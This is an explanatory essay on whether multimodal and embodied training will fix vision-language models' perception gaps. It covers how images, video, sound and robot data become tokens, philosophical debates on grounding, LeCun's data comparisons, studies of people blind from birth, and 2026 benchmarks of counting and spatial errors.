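# Will multimodal and embodied training close the perception gaps in AI?

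## What is a perception gap, and how do models take in images, sound and movement?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The leading AI assistants of 2026 work this way, and their abilities are uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports that AI systems have helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also reports that models from several companies give the wrong number when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (the correct answer is four).

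One explanation is that such models learned mostly from text, and that images, video, sound and robot experience will supply what text lacks. Judging this explanation requires knowing which failures count as failures of perception, and what information from a photograph or recording reaches a model.

### Which failures are failures of perception

A perception-rooted gap is a task that most people do easily and that a model fails because it does not extract or use what is visible, audible or physically present. A wrong answer about a picture can also have other causes. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked models to count structures in network diagrams and added two controls, one asking them to transcribe the drawing and the other asking the same counting question in text with no picture. When they reasoned in words, most of the Gemini models read small drawings correctly but then miscounted,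 more often as the true answer grew larger, so better perception would not have fixed those errors. When the main model used code to count, it counted correctly even on 10 × 10 grids if it had an exact transcription, and the main limit was then reading the drawing. Two readings of the same upright image gave an exact transcription for 57 of 96 large grids. A second reading of a rotated copy, with checks on cropped sections, raised that to 86.

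The definition covers both extracting information and using it, and a model can do one without the other. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time and judged whether a single cropped shape belonged to a given class correctly 95.9% of the time, yet it counted the members of that class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. The paper concludes that most of the errors do not come from misreading individual shapes. That inference is weaker than it looks because small errors add up. If misreadings were independent, a model with 95.9% accuracy on each shape would classify eight shapes all correctly only about 72% of the time. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives clearer evidence. One model made a judgment that depended on the number of coloured blocks, and it was right 35.0% of the time from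 the images but 74.2% of the time when it received its own earlier counts as text. It could recover the counts and reason from them, but it did not reliably do both when working from the picture.

The line between perception and reasoning is partly a matter of convention. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies an error as perceptual only if it concerns a property explicitly present in the visual signal, such as size or facing direction. It puts errors in inferring what a picture implies in a separate class. Under this classification, 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts were perceptual errors, 41% were inference errors, and 5% were errors in abstract reasoning.

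Many of the tasks at issue are visual primitives, which are basic operations such as counting, following a line, comparing lengths or judging which object is in front. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 such skills into four families (fine discrimination, tracking, spatial perception and pattern recognition) and notes that people acquire the core skills before they can speak. Some primitives take more than a single glance. Psychologists have found that people trace a curve by moving their attention along it, and that the task gets harder as the curve grows longer or more cluttered. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) uses that research to interpret models' errors. Models fail differently from people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), they tended to lose a path at its very beginning, whereas gradual drift would have caused errors later.

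### From pixels to visual tokens

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual design converts the grid into such a sequence in four steps, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains for beginners.

1. The software cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 image in 14-pixel patches gives 224 / 14 = 16 patches along each side, and so 16 × 16 = 256 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 588 numbers.
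2. A learned matrix turns each patch's 588 numbers into one vector, and the model keeps track of where in the image the patch was.
3. The visual encoder, a neural network, refines the 256 vectors through self-attention, an operation in which each vector takes in information from all the others. The results are the visual tokens.
4. A connecting layer, the projector, converts the visual tokens into vectors of the length that the language model expects. They then join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence.

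The encoder E turns an image I into visual tokens X = E(I), and the projector P turns these into Z = P(X). Given a question q, the language model writes its answer y one token at a time, each with probability p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, Z, q). The language model therefore never receives the pixels. Later reasoning cannot recover from Z any detail lost in encoding or projection, although a model with suitable tools can crop or enlarge the picture and encode it again.

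Each visual token thus summarises 588 colour values and, after the third step, also carries context from elsewhere in the picture, as *ConvCue* (2026) notes. This stage does not always compress the patch severely, since a vector can have more entries than the patch had colour values. Which details survive depends on what the training rewarded. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with their captions, and captions seldom include a line's exact position. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes the resulting features as missing fine visual detail.

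The projector may also merge tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the open model Gemma 3 processes the 896 × 896 images it accepts. Patches of 14 pixels give a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors, and averaging shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. The language model receives 256 tokens, the same number as for the small image, although this image has sixteen times as many pixels. Each token now covers a square 56 pixels wide, or 9,408 colour values.

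This helps explain why a task that is easy for a person may be awkward for a model. A thin line running straight across the picture passes through at least 16 of the 256 squares. No single token represents the whole line, so the model has to connect the pieces. Where two lines cross inside one square, it also has to work out which pieces belong to the same line.

### Video, sound and robot data

Video enters most models as a series of still images. Gemini models take one frame per second by default, and according to Google Cloud's *Video understanding*, Gemini 3 uses 70 tokens for each frame, or 280 at high resolution. A minute of video at the default settings therefore becomes 4,200 visual tokens. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second, the model never receives 29 of every 30, and Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail. Newer Gemini models can instead choose which moments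 to load and at what frame rate. In *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, Doshi and Lučić (2026) recommend this mode for split-second events and for counting. Some other models compress video across time. According to An, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, Kimi K2.5 averages image patches over consecutive frames. This saves tokens but may lose the small changes that make up motion.

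Models usually take in sound as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a recording has at each pitch from moment to moment. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that measures 128 bands of pitch every 10 milliseconds. Its audio encoder condenses 16 of these measurements into one token, so each token covers 160 milliseconds (6.25 tokens a second). The alternative is to convert sound into discrete codes from a fixed vocabulary, which the model can process and produce much as it does words. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) combines both methods at 25 tokens a second. An and colleagues point out, however, that discrete codes lose fine detail because they force a continuous signal into a limited vocabulary.

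Unlike photographs and recordings, robot data includes a record of what the body did. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes a typical training example: a camera image, an instruction in words, the recent positions of the robot's arm and gripper, and the short sequence of movements that an expert demonstrator made next. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model further trained to output robot movements. It learns to reproduce the demonstrator's movements from the image, instruction and positions.

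The same pairs of observations and actions can also train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next view from a moving robot's camera, given four frames and a navigation command written as text. Ordinary film is action-free video, meaning it has no record of the motor commands or forces behind what it shows. Researchers can infer a substitute for the missing actions, called a latent action, by training a network to encode what changed between two frames, as in *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026). This still leaves an embodiment gap, the mismatch between the body in the film, such as a human hand, and the robot that must act.

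### Attaching vision, or training with it from the start

There are two main ways to build a model that takes in all this. In late fusion, developers take a finished language model and a separately trained visual encoder, and train the combination on images with text. In native multimodal pretraining, also called early fusion, one model learns from text and sensor data together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) found that, at any given size, early fusion preserved performance on text while late fusion did better on vision. Late fusion's advantage on vision shrank with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large keeps half of it. Its disadvantage on text stayed about the same, so the case for native training gets stronger as models grow.

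An and colleagues also use the word "native" for models that keep separate encoders and feed their output into a shared network. The Qwen team calls Qwen3.5-Omni natively omnimodal, though its audio passes through a separately trained encoder. Even Tong and colleagues, who trained their main network from scratch, by default passed images through a frozen encoder from an earlier project. They had good reason to start from scratch, because if a language model already knows a great deal before it sees its first image, it is hard to tell what it learned from images and what it learned from text.

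Native models also differ in what they are trained to predict. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model is scored only on predicting text, with pictures as context. Tong and colleagues trained their model to predict visual content as well. A model can do this by generating the missing or future frames themselves (pixel generation) or by predicting an abstract representation of them (latent prediction). Two models could therefore receive the same pictures but be rewarded quite differently for picking up what is in them.

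### Three things that closing the gap can mean

The most modest aim is parity with people's average score. On BabyVision, Chen and colleagues report 94.1% for adults and 49.7% for the best model they tested. A model that reached parity would still be wrong about roughly one simple picture in seventeen.

Reliability, being right every time, is a stricter standard, and it has its own measures. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k tries is right; pass^k counts it only if all k are right. Suppose a model has probability p of being right on each try, independently of the others. Then

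pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries, its chance of being right at least once (pass@4) is above 99.999%, and its chance of being right all four times (pass^4) is 88.5%. But real errors are seldom independent. A model that always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and always fails the other three scores 97% on both measures.

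The two measures distinguish a missing ability from an inconsistent one. Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of their questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Those models mostly have the ability but apply it unevenly. The questions grew out of prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the scores are weak evidence about easy questions in general. Counting in *HumanSightBench* (2026) looks more like a missing ability, since models averaged only 16.0% there with three chances at each item (pass@3).

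The most ambitious aim is for physical understanding to carry over to text, so that a model that has watched many things fall, spill and collide gives better answers to written questions about them. This is close to the idea of grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality", which suggests that this benefit should exist. In their experiments, adding video to the training data barely changed how well the model predicted text. This shows that video does little harm to language, but predicting the next word of web text is a crude test of whether a model understands physical events such as spilling.

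Progress on one of these aims does not guarantee progress on the others. A model could match average human performance on pictures, yet still vary erratically from one try to the next and answer text questions about the physical world no better than before.

### Two questions inside one

Whether multimodal and embodied training will close the gap depends on whether sensor data is what models are missing and whether present architectures can use it. For the largest multimodal models, more data alone is unlikely to be the answer. The Qwen team trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. If such a model still lacks something that only the senses supply, it more plausibly needs a different kind of data, such as recordings that include the actions and forces behind what they show.

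The second question arises because new data passes through the same pipeline as the old data. More video of fast movement is of limited use to a model that samples one frame a second, and more pictures of tangled lines may not help much if the encoder discards the points where they cross. But training can change what an encoder keeps, so a failure in today's models is not enough to show that their architecture is the cause. To tell whether the data or the architecture is responsible, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed.

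## Why think that text leaves out something only the senses can supply?

The hope that sensor data will close the gap draws on an older idea that words alone do not connect to the world. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues note in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) that researchers often cite adding vision as a way to make this connection, but that its benefit for meaning and reasoning has yet to be shown.

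People who hold this idea may mean that a system trained only on text produces words that are not about anything. They may instead mean that it lacks knowledge of the physical world, such as what happens to the water when someone tips a full glass, or that it lacks perceptual skill, such as the ability to count the mugs in a photograph. Benchmarks can test knowledge and skill because the questions have right answers, but correct answers don't settle whether the system's words mean anything.

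### Do words need the senses to have meaning?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the worry about meaning its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Many AI programs of his time manipulated symbols by explicit rules that referred only to the symbols' shapes. Harnad asked how such symbols could have a meaning of their own, and not just in the heads of the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more characters. A codebreaker might manage this by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, but a person with no first language would have nothing to start from.

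Harnad's solution was to build meaning up from the senses in layers. An iconic representation is a copy of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, and it lets us compare one horse with another. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" names that category. Existing words can then be combined to define new ones, so anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse". The theory therefore requires a direct link to perception only for the elementary words.

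Language models do not fit Harnad's target exactly, because they are neural networks, which he considered good candidates for learning the features that define a category. But a text-only model still receives only words, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies his argument directly to text. Harnad also rejected finishing a symbol system first and connecting it to sensors afterwards, because he thought this badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. Doubts about attaching vision to a finished language model follow the same reasoning.

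Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model trained only on text receives many examples of e and none of i, so they argue that it cannot learn the pairing, however much text it has.

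In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the statistics of the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. The impersonation works in small talk. But when the other speaker describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only offer vague praise. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful reply.

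The story makes a claim about meaning but also a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has fared badly. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail on new problems about things it had never seen. But language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore imagine an octopus that nobody ever catches out, and ask whether its messages would mean anything, which no test of its answers could decide.

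Bender and Koller also accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. A model trained on text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs would have no way to learn to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", because nothing would link the photographs to the text. Even matching sound and pictures may not be enough. Bender and Koller cite research in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. If machines are similar, they need interaction, which more video will not supply.

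Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the senses have any special role in meaning. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, through some chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information. This history makes error possible. Certain neurons evolved to detect edges, so it is an error when they fire without an edge present.

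In their view, a model trained on text can meet both conditions. The people who wrote the text had contact with the world, and a model learns about enriched uranium much as most people do, from what others have said. Developers then train the model further to give truthful answers, which favours internal states that help it get facts right. This last step is weaker because, if human raters judge the answers, training rewards answers that match what the raters believe, and a state's function might only be to please them. The step is more convincing where a computer can check the answer, as with programs and mathematical proofs.

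The same paper describes an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do throughout their lives. A model that learned to predict these recordings would have a far richer link to the senses than any language model, but it would still be learning patterns in data that people had produced, with no direct access to the things themselves. Any objection to text on these grounds would therefore apply to the recordings too. In a 2026 blog post of the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that multimodal input and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. They consider vision-language-action models a more interesting case, because training these models favours internal states that help a robot's actions succeed.

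Critics reject this account, but their objections give little support to the sensory explanation. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* holds that words get their meanings from speakers' intentions and similar attitudes, which language models lack. A video feed does not obviously supply intentions. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) objects that a theory of grounding is only one more description in words, and that a description is not a connection to the world. This objection would apply equally to Harnad's theory.

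Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, takes up the more general question of whether thought requires senses at all. He imagines a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery, but can judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description doesn't seem contradictory, so he takes such a being to be possible unless someone can show that thought depends on the senses in some hidden way. He considers several arguments that it does and finds the same flaw in each. Some concepts plausibly depend on sensory experience, the environment or the body, but ruling out the imagined being would require all concepts to do so, and "two" seems to be an exception.

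Chalmers argues that if this being could also read and write, it could think about particular people and substances, as anyone can think about a president they know only from newspapers. But he accepts that it could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", or bodily actions such as dancing. It would be like Mary in the well-known thought experiment, who learns about colour while living in a black-and-white room. He thinks it arguably could not fully grasp space either, though it could conceive of it mathematically. This limit matters most for perception gaps, since so many visual primitives are spatial. Chalmers shows at most what some possible thinker could do, and he does not claim that language models think. But his argument means that a lack of senses does not prove a lack of understanding.

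### Does text contain enough about the physical world?

Suppose that a model trained on text can mean what it writes. It may still know too little about physical things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, has supported this view with a calculation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. He compared this with a language model that trains on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each:

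child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

model: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

On these figures the child has received about 58 times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

His later figures are very different. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a 2026 conference in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision. A blog post, Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, quotes the calculation behind these figures, which uses a rate of only about one megabyte a second for the optic nerve.

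| | 2024 figures | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve, bytes per second | 20 million | 1 million |
| Child's visual data by age four | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data ÷ text | 58 | 0.6 |

LeCun rounds the child's revised total up to 10¹⁴. The ratio has fallen by a factor of 100, so the calculation no longer shows that a child receives more data than a language model. It still shows how quickly a child receives data, since he estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's training text.

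Neither version measures what a learner could get from the data, because bytes are not the same as information. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a certain event carries none. A minute of film of a blank wall, at 30 frames a second, contains 1,800 frames but hardly more information than one of them. Text is less repetitive, and people have already selected what goes into it. When Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised a similar objection in 2024, LeCun replied that the world is much richer than anything language can express. That may be true, but it is a point about the kind of information in each source and does not depend on the byte count.

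Redundant video can still be useful, because a model that learns by prediction needs regularities. It would learn nothing from pure noise, which has no redundancy. But the objection does undermine counting every byte. LeCun wants models to ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet as it comes into view, yet his total includes those details.

Qwen3.5-Omni offers a more direct check on the importance of quantity, because its audio-visual training data lasts more than 6,000 times as long as the waking hours of LeCun's four-year-old. The largest multimodal models no longer fit LeCun's view, reported by Brown University (2026), that developers of language models tend to ignore images, video and audio. The comparison with a child is still imperfect, because these models may skip most frames and they watch without acting. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*,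 LeCun describes infants of about eight months who throw one toy after another from a highchair and watch each one fall. The infants choose what to test, which they could not do by watching a recording of someone else's toys.

The better argument for sensory data is that text leaves out particular kinds of fact. Writers seldom mention what every reader can see. Bender and Koller give the example of "four-legged dogs", a phrase people rarely write because nearly all dogs have four legs. Other facts are hard to put into words, such as exactly how a water bottle looks as it turns. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text is enough for meaning, but even they accept that recordings from their imaginary implant would hold much information about the world that language models presumably cannot get. They treat this as a difference of degree.

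Text does preserve a surprising amount of perceptual structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found that the arrangement of colour words in language models' internal representations corresponds to their arrangement in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. In a 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, some colour words with their RGB codes, and it then did well at producing codes for other colour words. They also drew small grids out of text characters and taught models a few directions, such as left or north. GPT-3 could apply what it had learned even when they rotated the grids.

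These were early models, so the results show what text alone could supply several years ago. But a model can know the structure of a domain without knowing which things in the world fill it. It might learn from text that red is more like orange than like green, and still be unable to tell which patch of light is red. Patel and Pavlick's examples linked a few colour words to colours, and the model extended the link to others. This fits Harnad's theory better than it fits the idea that every fact about appearance needs its own sensory evidence. A modest amount of sensory data may teach a model a lot if text has already supplied the structure.

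### What people who are blind from birth know about appearance

Studying people who have never seen is another way to find out how much language can convey. In 2019 the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked sighted adults and adults blind from birth to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

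The exception is informative because sighted people found colour the easiest property to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people were instead inferring an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and how it lived. For example, someone who knows that bats are mammals with wings can infer that a bat has fur and is shaped somewhat like a bird.

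Two groups replied to the study and disagreed about what language provides. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan argued that patterns in which words occur together carry information about appearance, and that blind people could learn from these patterns without explicit reasoning. Markus Ostarek, Jeroen van Paridon and Guillermo Montero-Melis argued that sighted people's language is a poor guide to the typical colours of animals, which would explain why blind and sighted people differed most on colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny maintained that inference was essential. The dispute matters less for language models than for psychology, since a system that learns from text can use both word patterns and inference.

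In a further study, published in 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow as the colour of a banana. Yet the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do and made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects. For example, both groups thought two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour serves a purpose.

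This is good evidence that a person can learn much about how things look without sight, but weaker evidence about a system with no senses at all. Blind people handle objects, hear them and move among them, and touch alone conveys a great deal about shape, size and texture. Chalmers makes a similar point about Helen Keller, the deafblind author, who had touch, taste and smell and was not deaf or blind from birth. He thinks that a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think, at least with present medicine. The studies also concern only knowledge about appearance, and learning that an elephant is grey and wrinkled does not teach a person how to find one in a photograph.

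### Why seeing and moving are hard for machines

The argument about skill starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that computers could play board games and do well on intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. LeCun's version is that language models can pass the bar exam, but no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear a table and load a dishwasher on the first try like a ten-year-old. The Next Web reports that in 2026 he was still pointing to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

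Models that help to prove theorems but miscount coffee mugs follow the same pattern, but the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning only briefly, so people find the older skills effortless and underestimate their complexity. If he was right, a child does not learn to see from four years of experience alone, and LeCun's calculation leaves out what the child inherited. Harnad also allowed that some of the feature detectors behind our categories may be innate, although he thought that people must learn most of them. An engineer has to replace that inheritance through the design of the model or much more training data.

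A model cannot count the objects in an image it never receives, so in that sense perceptual skill requires sensory input. It is still an open question whether more or different sensory training would improve the perceptual skills of a model that already receives images. The models that miscounted the mugs had trained on pictures, so their errors cannot come simply from having learned about the world through words.

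## What do the best models still fail to see?

The best-known early tests of basic vision in AI models date from 2024. *Vision Language Models Are Blind* reported that leading models often could not tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. BLINK turned classic computer-vision tasks into questions and found a large gap between models and people, as *HumanSightBench* notes. Those results are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

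Three tests from October and November 2026 cover current models, and their results appear at first to conflict. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, answers 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try in one test, while its close predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scores 53.6% in another.

### Three tests of what people find easy

Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* in November. Kelly and colleagues started with elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

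Each original question has three variants, and the four together form a family. The exam has 136 families, or 544 questions, 316 of which include an image, according to Rojas in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026). Under the strictest scoring rule, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times. The five best models, all of which solved every family at least once, averaged 85.8% under this rule, as mentioned earlier. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

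That average is below the same models' 96% to 98% on a single try, but much higher than random errors would produce. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass a family with probability 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The leading models' errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families, which they answer inconsistently.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which the companies Scale AI and Elorian published in October, tests whether models can draw the inferences that people draw from a scene, beyond what it plainly shows. It has 288 images and 234 video clips, each with one question. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 grades each answer against a list of required points. One image shows a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would need to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol replied that it needed power and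 a program to turn its wheels, but didn't mention that someone has to turn it over first.

Twenty people scored 93.1% on this test. GPT-6 Astra came first among 25 models with 53.6%, and most models scored below 40%. When GPT-6 Astra answered the same questions without the images and videos, its score fell to 6.6%, and it passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three tries. Guessing from the wording therefore explains little of its 53.6%.

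ByteDance researchers released HumanSightBench in November. Its 2,876 questions, each about a single image, cover skills such as reading text, interpreting charts, tracing lines and counting. A question was included only if three people, working independently, answered it correctly within 60 seconds. One image shows a little fox whose head faces the viewer while its eyes look to the left. When asked which way the fox is looking, four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered "toward the observer" on all three tries.

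The test uses pass@3, so a model needs only one right answer in three tries. GPT-6 Astra again scored highest, with 65.6%, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max with 63.9%. It also came first on counting, but answered only 36 of 131 questions correctly (27.5%).

| Test | Role of AI models in choosing questions | What counts as success | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | At least one of five models had to get the original question wrong | One right answer, or all 16 in a family | 90.8% on one try | 97.8% on one try; 92.4% of families |
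| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | None described | One answer that makes every required point | 93.1% | 53.6% |
| *HumanSightBench* | Researchers removed questions that models already handled well | At least one right answer in three | All three reviewers right on each question | 65.6% |

### Which errors recur

Models do worse with pictures than with text. In Humanity's First Exam, visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Models were therefore about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had an image, or more than twice as likely if some of the other errors also occurred on questions with images.

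Counting is the clearest single weakness. Rojas reports that miscounted objects account for 23% of all wrong answers in the exam. In an earlier round of HumanSightBench testing, 62% of the counting questions were never answered correctly by any of the eight models. One of these questions was how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and the open model Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16.

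Counting the rings is also not clearly easy for people. To finish within 60 seconds, a reviewer would have to count almost two matching rings a second while rejecting all the others. Some of the difficulty in this category may come from having to count carefully for a long time, which is a different problem from being unable to count a few mugs.

Errors about space are even more common in the exam, where mistakes about position, direction or the course of a path make up 31% of wrong answers. Humanity's Sixth Sense divides such errors more finely. In 12% of failures the model misjudged which way something was facing, in another 12% it misjudged size, distance or fit, and in 9% it assumed that two things overlapping in the image were next to each other in space. One question was how many people with white hair could touch a light pole without moving. GPT-6 Astra counted a man who appears right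 beside the pole, but nobody with white hair was close enough to reach it. On questions about whether one thing would fit into or work with another, such as a car and a parking space, 62% of failures came from misjudging size or fit.

Models sometimes report what an image is likely to contain rather than what it shows. HumanSightBench includes a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four models all read this as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout and a plausible word for such a bubble. Their error with the fox may be similar, since a face turned toward the viewer usually has eyes that look at the viewer. These are only two examples, and HumanSightBench does not measure how often models make this kind of mistake.

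In Humanity's Sixth Sense, the most common failure is overlooking the detail that decides the answer (21% of failures), followed by misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Overlooked details account for 28% of failures on videos and 15% on images, perhaps because videos contain more details.

Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes in this breakdown from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the image or video. It could not check whether GPT-6 Sol had missed that the robot was upside down, or had noticed but failed to see why it mattered. The finding that 53% of failures were perceptual is therefore approximate. The figure is still surprising, because reviewers rejected any task that a sharp close-up would have settled. Many models seem to go wrong before they reach the inference that the test is meant to measure.

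Models from different companies also tend to fail in the same way. When five or more models failed a task in Humanity's Sixth Sense, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. The type of task predicted the reason well, but the model hardly predicted it. The errors are therefore unlikely to be mostly quirks of one company's training.

### Whether thinking longer or looking closer helps

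Most of these models can spend more effort on reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues found that this helped far less with visual questions than with text. Humanity's Sixth Sense draws a similar conclusion, but its results show a moderate benefit for the best model. GPT-6 Astra's average score across the eleven types of task, weighted by their size, rises from about 40% at medium effort to about 50% at the maximum. Its score for working out what is within reach stayed at 22%.

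The paper also highlights a case in which more effort seemed to hurt. GPT-6 Astra's score for reconstructing past events fell by 14 points when it moved from high effort to the next level up. But the model had one try at each of 50 tasks, so the drop amounts to seven tasks and may be due to chance.

Tools help more. Four models attempted 388 of the tasks inside coding agents, software that lets a model write and run programs to crop, enlarge or otherwise examine an image. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%, but the models produced 12 to 14 times as much reasoning. OpenAI's agent, Codex, added only 5 to 8 percentage points to its two models' scores, at much lower cost. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with Codex, reached 59.3%, still far below people's scores.

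Across the four models, failures from overlooked details fell from 154 to 110 and failures from misjudged size or fit fell from 137 to 105, but failures from confusing overlap in the image with closeness in space barely changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging part of a photograph can reveal a small object, but it adds no information about depth. The photographs often contain that information already, since people judge depth in them from cues such as relative size and which objects block others.

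Models struggle with video partly because they receive too little of it. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when the researchers raised the limit on still frames from 10 to 500. Even then, it received at most two frames a second, reduced to 768 pixels on the longer side, so some of its remaining errors on video may concern details missing from those frames.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The three tests differ in how their makers chose the questions, and such choices can change a score dramatically. Suppose that five models each fail 2% of easy questions, independently of one another. A test that keeps only the questions that at least one of them failed will keep

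1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% of the questions,

and on those questions each model's error rate will be

0.02 / 0.096 ≈ 21%.

The same five models now have an error rate ten times as high as before. If they had all failed exactly the same questions, each would now score zero.

Humanity's First Exam used a mild form of this filter. An original question qualified if any one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and the five included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. One wrong answer from one model is weak evidence that a question is hard. Kelly and colleagues applied the filter in May and June 2026, and most of the models in the final test were newer than those used in the filter. Both facts help explain why the leading models scored 96% to 98% on questions chosen for their difficulty.

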